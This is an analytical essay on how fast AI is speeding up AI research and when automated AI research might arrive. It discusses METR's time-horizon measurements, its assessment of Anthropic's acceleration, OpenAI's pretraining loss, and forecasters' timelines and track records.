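Weighting by human time also limits what the share can show about judgement. A decision to abandon a project may take an afternoon and save a year of work, but it counts the same as an afternoon of routine coding. Claude could therefore lead most of the work by this measure while people still made nearly all the decisions that determined whether the work was worth doing.

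Outsiders can't easily check how much of AI research humans still do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data about the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### METR's tests of judgement

METR tested judgement directly in its November 2026 update. Kinniment and colleagues included longer and costlier tasks, on which the exponential trend continued, as well as open-ended tasks relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America summarises the results, citing an article in MIT Technology Review.

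In one of these, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. The test is realistic because METR designs evaluations as part of its research, so its staff know what they would use. But the scores come from a single organisation and partly reflect its needs.

In another task, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. The task tests whether a model can recognise good reasoning when there is no answer to look up. Since nobody can prove which philosophical arguments are good, the ratings used as the standard presumably came from people, so a model could lose points for disagreeing with them even when it had good reasons.

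Newer models had nevertheless improved at evaluation design. METR rated models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". If METR's staff still found no design useful, the bar was presumably lower than the standard a design would have to meet for them to adopt it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

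### Naam's comparison

Naam argues that the gap between tidy benchmarks and messy work is enormous. Benchmark designers tend to choose clear-cut tasks because they need ones that a computer can score. The internal 80 percent horizons are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam's ratios of benchmark to internal horizons, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, imply benchmark horizons of about 6.6 and 6.2 hours. The original *AI 2027* scenario implies horizons more than 110 times as long as the internal ones. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or METR's trend would predict.

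The 12-minute figure is consistent with OpenAI's published success rates. A curve of the type METR uses, drawn through the two October rates with each placed at the logarithmic midpoint of its band of task lengths, gives an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes. The 16 minutes is an extrapolation, since both bands contain much longer tasks.

The same calculation for March gives 13 minutes at 80 percent and 51 minutes at 50 percent. Over seven months, the 80 percent horizon barely changed, while the 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months. Naam's finding of slow growth may therefore depend heavily on his choice of the 80 percent level. The agents seem to have improved mostly on tasks they used to fail and become only slightly more reliable on short ones.

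One of the three objections Naam lists to his comparison is that he converted Epoch's capabilities index into time horizons, and another index might give a different answer. In November, METR measured a 50 percent horizon of about 40 hours for the best models. The 80 percent horizons of recent models have been between a tenth and a quarter as long as their 50 percent horizons, so the best models' 80 percent horizon would be roughly 4 to 10 hours. That is far below the 26.7 hours Naam derived for the best models in September, but it agrees with his 6.6 and 6.2 hours. The objection therefore weakens his largest ratios, 133 and 177, much more than the ratios of 33 and 41.

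Direct measurements also have problems. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that METR flagged the model's behaviour in some attempts. Counting those attempts as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, excluding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these results robust. Errors in the human completion times matter less, since ErnestScribbler found that even a large systematic error would change time horizons only by a factor of 2.3.

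If Anthropic is far ahead of its rivals, that could explain part of the gap between the best models anywhere and OpenAI's internal results, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's model with itself. Anthropic has not published comparable success rates, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its agents do better on real work.

The third objection, that some tasks are impossible for anyone, is more serious. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that is in another team's system, or to reproduce a result that arose by chance. METR's benchmark contains few tasks like this, if any. The table shows what OpenAI's success rates would be on the possible tasks if the same share of tasks in each band were impossible.

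| Share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October | Benchmark horizon (6.6 hours) compared with October |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 13 min | 16 min | 24 times as long |
| 10% | 15 min | 26 min | 15 times as long |
| 20% | 19 min | 44 min | 9 times as long |

Nobody has published the true share. If it were 20 percent, the gap would still be large, but the 80 percent horizon would have doubled about every six months instead of barely changing.

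Researchers' choices about what to delegate may distort the internal figures too. If they delegate only tasks they expect an agent to complete, the measured internal horizon will be too long. But a task can be worth delegating even when the agent will probably fail. If writing the request takes ten minutes, a four-hour task with a 10 percent chance of success is worth delegating, since the average saving is 24 minutes. Researchers who reason this way will record low success rates even with good agents. As agents improve, these researchers will delegate harder tasks of the same length, so success rates will rise more slowly than ability.

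It also matters whose working time the estimates describe. METR's horizons refer to capable newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on tasks from METR's own code. OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human would take". If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, who know their code well, a 12-minute task could take a newcomer 1 to 3.6 hours. The benchmark horizon would then be only about two to seven times as long as the internal one.

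Measuring ability in human time may also exaggerate the gap between the benchmark horizon and Naam's internal horizons. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks barely get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes, and both internal horizons fall in that range. If the same is true of research tasks, an agent with a 12-minute horizon is almost as capable as one with a 30-minute horizon, and the benchmark horizon is only 13 times as long as 30 minutes.

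Naam is right that a model with a 40-hour horizon can't be trusted with a week of ordinary research. OpenAI's agents failed more than half the time on tasks of two to four hours when they worked without help. But the internal records don't support a fixed ratio of 33 to 1, because plausible corrections reduce it to between 2 to 1 and 15 to 1, and some of those corrections may overlap.

### Is judgement a threshold?

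Models that improve at checkable tasks, such as code and mathematics, should also improve at research judgement if it follows the same trend, though perhaps several years later. But judgement may be a threshold that this trend does not cross, in which case models will keep improving at code and mathematics while still choosing poor research questions.

METR's ratings of models at evaluation design improved within a year, which is some evidence for the first possibility. But two verbal grades show only that newer models are better. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size. This applies especially to grades like "clearly below" and "borderline above", so we can't use them to calculate when a model will design evaluations that METR wants to use.

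GPT-6.2 Astra is evidence for the second possibility. If Mowshowitz is right, OpenAI's models became better at hard problems but worse at working out what users want. Understanding a request is easier than choosing a research programme, so a model that fails to understand requests should not be ahead at choosing research programmes. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls such an uneven profile "jagged", because a model can match experts at many difficult tasks and fail at others that most people find simple. Judgement may therefore have no single place on a scale of difficulty.

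*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers no, based on early evidence from an evaluation called InnovationEval. This result describes current models and is compatible with success on easier research tasks either extending to harder ones later or failing to.

Go programs faced a similar obstacle until DeepMind trained a network on millions of examples with known results to judge unfinished positions. AI companies could try training models to judge research ideas using records of past experiments and their results. Chan and colleagues cite an early success in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases outperforming human experts.

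Those systems only had to choose between two ideas that someone had already proposed, and a benchmark determined the right answer. No company has millions of finished research programmes to learn from, and the value of a new question may not become clear for years. If the present trend continues, AI therefore seems likely to develop good judgement about small experiments, which give results in days. Reinforcement learning as developers now use it might not produce good judgement about which questions to pursue, even if another method later does.

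## Forecasting automated AI research from measured tasks

METR measures time horizons on tasks that a computer can score, and forecasters use these horizons to estimate when AI systems will be able to do a researcher's whole job. The calculation is simple but depends on several assumptions, and changing some of them can move the estimated date by more than a year.

### A worked extrapolation

Suppose the best agent has a 50 percent time horizon of 20 hours, half of METR's November 2026 figure, and that horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months. The target is a task of one working month, or 167 hours. The wait is then

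3.6 × log2(167/20) = 3.6 × 3.06 = 11 months

Starting from METR's 40-hour horizon would require one fewer doubling and bring the date forward to about seven months, so a twofold error in the starting horizon matters fairly little.

The difference between benchmark tasks and real research can matter much more. If horizons on real research are 33 times shorter, as Naam's comparison for OpenAI suggests, agents need another five doublings, which take 18 months. This delay is the same for every milestone if the gap stays constant, but grows for later milestones if the gap widens. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

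| Assumptions | Months to target |
|---|---|
| 20-hour horizon, doubling every 3.6 months, 167-hour target | 11 |
| Agents must succeed 80 percent of the time | 18 to 23 |
| Horizons double every 7 months, METR's original estimate | 21 |
| The target is a working year (2,000 hours) | 24 |
| Research horizons are 33 times shorter | 29 |
| Research horizons are 33 times shorter and double every 5 months | 41 |

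The 80 percent row assumes that 80 percent horizons stay a tenth to a quarter as long as 50 percent horizons. OpenAI's internal success rates imply roughly the five-month doubling time in the last row. The corrections discussed earlier reduce the factor from 33 to between 2 and 15, which would add 4 to 14 months to the first row instead of 18.

Every row is also based on the assumptions that a month of research differs from the tasks METR measures only in length, and that AI doesn't need to reach a minimum level of research judgement before it can do that research.

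### Must horizons grow faster than exponentially?

Some forecasters argue that even a 3.6-month doubling time is too cautious, because horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially if an AI system will ever be able to do everything people do. People can carry out projects of any length, so that system's horizon would be infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, who co-wrote METR's original paper, discussed whether horizons were already growing faster than exponentially.

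Steady gains in error repair could make an agent's horizon grow faster and faster. If an agent repairs a fraction r of its mistakes, its horizon is proportional to 1/(1 − r). Raising r from 50 to 60 percent lengthens the horizon by a quarter, and raising it from 80 to 90 percent doubles it. At 100 percent, no error survives and the horizon is infinite.

If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months, even infinitely many doublings would take only 3.6/(1 − 0.9) = 36 months in total. The first few doublings would take almost as long as they would at a constant rate, so the assumption matters more the further agents are from the target. Agents would reach the 167-hour target after 10 months instead of the 11 needed at a constant rate, or after 21 instead of 29 if research horizons are 33 times shorter.

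The argument's definition of the goal is weak. METR's human testers succeeded only about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so an AI system could outperform them at every task length and still have a finite horizon. The argument also doesn't establish when growth would speed up. Exponential growth alone would bring agents to tasks that take a person a working year in 24 months, possibly well before any faster growth began.

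Growth that looks faster than exponential can also be temporary. In 2025, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* attributed the recent speed-up to developers rapidly expanding reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. It predicted that growth would return to the old rate once this training used about as much computing power as pretraining, and that the speed-up would bring the trend forward by less than a year. METR's November 2026 update counts against this prediction so far, since horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months.

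In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, Joel Becker of METR treats a straight line on a logarithmic chart as a sensible default. He says the line would flatten if growth in computing power slowed, and steepen with a major new architecture or AI systems that improve their own software. His default seems reasonable, because the argument for faster growth doesn't establish when the acceleration would start or how strong it would be.

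### Work that stays slow

An agent that does most of a researcher's work very quickly may still speed up research only modestly. Suppose AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Under Amdahl's law, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get. If AI makes tasks that took 90 percent of the time 100 times as fast, those tasks now take 0.9 percent of the original time. The other tasks still take 10 percent, so the whole job takes 10.9 percent of the original time, a speed-up of about 9.

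| Share of work affected | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Sceptics can point to the middle row, where doing 90 percent of the job instantly makes the whole job only ten times faster. Doing 99 percent instantly would make it a hundred times faster, so progress could seem disappointing until agents take over the last few tasks, and then accelerate abruptly.

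The formula assumes that the mix of work stays the same. A reader discussing an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what this implies for coding. If half of a team's time went on other work, and every project needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, then even instant coding could only double the amount of code. Anthropic had reported an eightfold increase, so its staff must be using more code per project. They may be testing more ideas, but they aren't necessarily finding eight times as many good ones.

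Computing power for experiments is the most discussed bottleneck. A thousand agents can propose many experiments, but the company has a fixed number of chips to run them on. If waiting for experiments takes 10 percent of research time and that wait doesn't shrink, adding agents can't speed up research more than tenfold.

But better AI could loosen that limit by finding bugs before a run starts, learning more from smaller experiments, or making the training code more efficient. If it halved the computing each experiment needed, the slow part would shrink to 5 percent of the original time and the speed-up in the example would rise from 9-fold to 17-fold. How far this can go is unclear, because some methods may only show their value in very large training runs, which need a lot of computing however carefully they are planned.

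### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

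METR publicly relied on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

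METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. The new rate is 1.9 times the old one, so AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and AI alone would produce about a 1.7-fold speed-up.

METR could compare Anthropic only with its own past, because there is no version of the company that works without AI, and other things changed over that period too. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) reports that two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. In another quotation, the researcher's favoured explanation is redacted and identified only as a factor other than AI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive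 evidence for AI's role.

The evidence that Anthropic redacted includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for a future model. Readers can't check this evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgement on the cause. METR had some independence, since it took no payment and disclosed the redactions, and the redacted evidence may well be stronger than what it could publish.

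They also can't easily distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting change of pace. Anthropic's Mythos models scored much higher than its earlier Opus models. If this was a one-time jump worth a year of progress, Anthropic would stay a year ahead of its old trend, but if its pace had doubled, it would gain another year on that trend every year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. dprkay found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well. In that case, progress has still accelerated, but by less than METR's main estimate.

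The assessment also covers only benchmark scores on well-specified tasks. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though some researchers saw "signs of life". The doubling is therefore good evidence that agents help researchers work faster, but much weaker evidence that agents can replace researchers.

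### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI did double Anthropic's progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in steps:

1. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If both used to contribute equally and only the methods speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2).
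2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. In a simple model, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times computing. Tripling it with the same computing takes nine times the labour.
3. Researchers find the easier improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour as time goes on.

Allowing for uncertainty about the first step, Cotra estimates four to nine times the labour initially and perhaps ten times today. This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff report informally. Cotra compares the gain to a researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth more than ten colleagues who have to coordinate.

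The result is very sensitive to METR's figure. With the equal split in the first step, progress at 1.3 times the old rate requires 2.6 times the labour, while progress at three times the old rate requires 25 times the labour. Neither estimate allows for harder discoveries.

A tenfold gain is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figures. By Amdahl's law, it requires removing 90 percent of the original working time. Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August. Even if that work took people no time, they would have to do the other 74 percent more than seven times as fast. AI helps with much of that work too, and its share has probably risen since August, so this isn't impossible. But staff estimates are weak evidence of a tenfold gain, because developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

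### OpenAI's pretraining loss

A second sign of acceleration came from a record of pretraining loss that OpenAI's chief scientist released in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A model that gives the correct next word a 50 percent chance has a loss of 0.69 on that word, and one that gives it a 60 percent chance has a loss of 0.51. Pachocki hopes companies will use the measure to agree on limits to the pace of development.

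In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a paper for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5. All the models were tested on the same code from OpenAI's own projects. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

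gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that doesn't need AI. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A company that solves an old problem and then uses its accumulated chips and ideas will improve very quickly for a while. If the faster rate lasted nine months, the average fall since late 2022 was about 0.047 a year, only twice the earlier rate. The catch-up explanation doesn't exclude a contribution from AI, but the curve alone can't separate them.

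Pretraining loss also leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes the company's own loss curve. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's o3 had roughly the same loss as GPT-4o but a much higher capability score (149 versus 127).

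The reverse may have happened in 2026, because the loss shows a sharp break that capability indexes do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for this gap, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. Whatever the reason, forecasters should not assume that a sevenfold change in loss means a sevenfold change in the pace of automation.

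### Forecasts for 2027 and for 2050

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, changed its forecast within a week of METR's assessment. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. Three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, put the chance of reaching this point before 2029 at 50 percent. In the group's models at that time, the speed-up that METR's figures imply had less than a 4 percent chance.

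| What the method extends | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| A straight line in agents' research taste (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| The research speed-up per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, limited to cases that match METR's 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

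The methods agree fairly well, but most rely on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's figures about itself, so an error in either would shift several dates together.

Forecasts of automation levels also depend on the choice of curve. A straight line through Claude's shares of Anthropic's work in February and August reaches 100 percent in early 2028, while an S-shaped curve passes 90 percent in early 2027. Neither curve can show whether the last few percent of the work contains the most important decisions.

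The full model's early date depends partly on how good it assumes agents already are at judgement. In its median case, agents had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. This is hard to reconcile with METR's November tests, in which METR staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. The full model treats taste as improving steadily along a scale, which applies the continuum assumption to the part of research with the slowest feedback.

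Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought separates two questions that these forecasts tend to combine: when AI will automate AI research, and whether progress will then keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings clearly favour an earlier date for automation. For the other question he divides the feedback loop into three stages:

| Stage | Davidson's view after METR's assessment |
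|---|---|
| More capable AI provides more research labour | much stronger than he had thought |
| More labour increases total research effort | slightly stronger, but computing could still limit it |
| More research effort makes AI more capable | a bit stronger |

The loop of AI improving AI research accelerates only if each improvement leads to a larger one. If each led to one 80 percent as large, the gains would fade and their total would approach five times the first. If each led to one 10 percent larger, progress would keep speeding up.

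Anthropic's progress doubled without faster growth in training compute. Davidson takes this as evidence against the extreme view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra compute. The doubling doesn't test a more moderate view, which he finds more plausible, that limited compute would stop the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates until it produces superintelligence, "could still go either way".

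A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) said 2047.

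This milestone is much broader than automated AI research. It includes every occupation in which success takes years to judge or data are scarce, so its date depends on the occupation that is hardest to automate. The panel also answered in April and May, before most of the mathematical results of 2026 and before METR's assessment.

Those differences explain only part of the gap. Lifland and colleagues also forecast AI that could automate all white-collar work, which is close to the panel's milestone, and gave it a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. They expect automated researchers to solve the remaining problems quickly. Someone who thinks many occupations have difficulties of their own, as driving did, would expect a long delay between automated AI research and the automation of all white-collar work.

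### Which forecasters have been wrong

People who expected faster AI progress have recently made more accurate forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were somewhat too optimistic. The leaders' six-month predictions typically came true in six to eighteen months.

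| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems around 2054 | September 2026 |
| Most forecasters: an 80 percent time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025: 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025: 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
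| Superforecasters: combined annualised revenue of $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd, a writer on AI who was more bullish than most, attributes his forecasting errors to two habits. He set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but the faster one continued. He also treated a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark as small, though on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

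*AI 2027* erred in the opposite direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of their scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

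This is a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, especially since its superforecasters belong to the group that erred most, but it is harder to judge how much earlier. Apart from revenue forecasts, the forecasts that were far too slow were about mathematics, coding and other verifiable tasks, where reinforcement learning works best. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little visible effect on employment and economic output by now.
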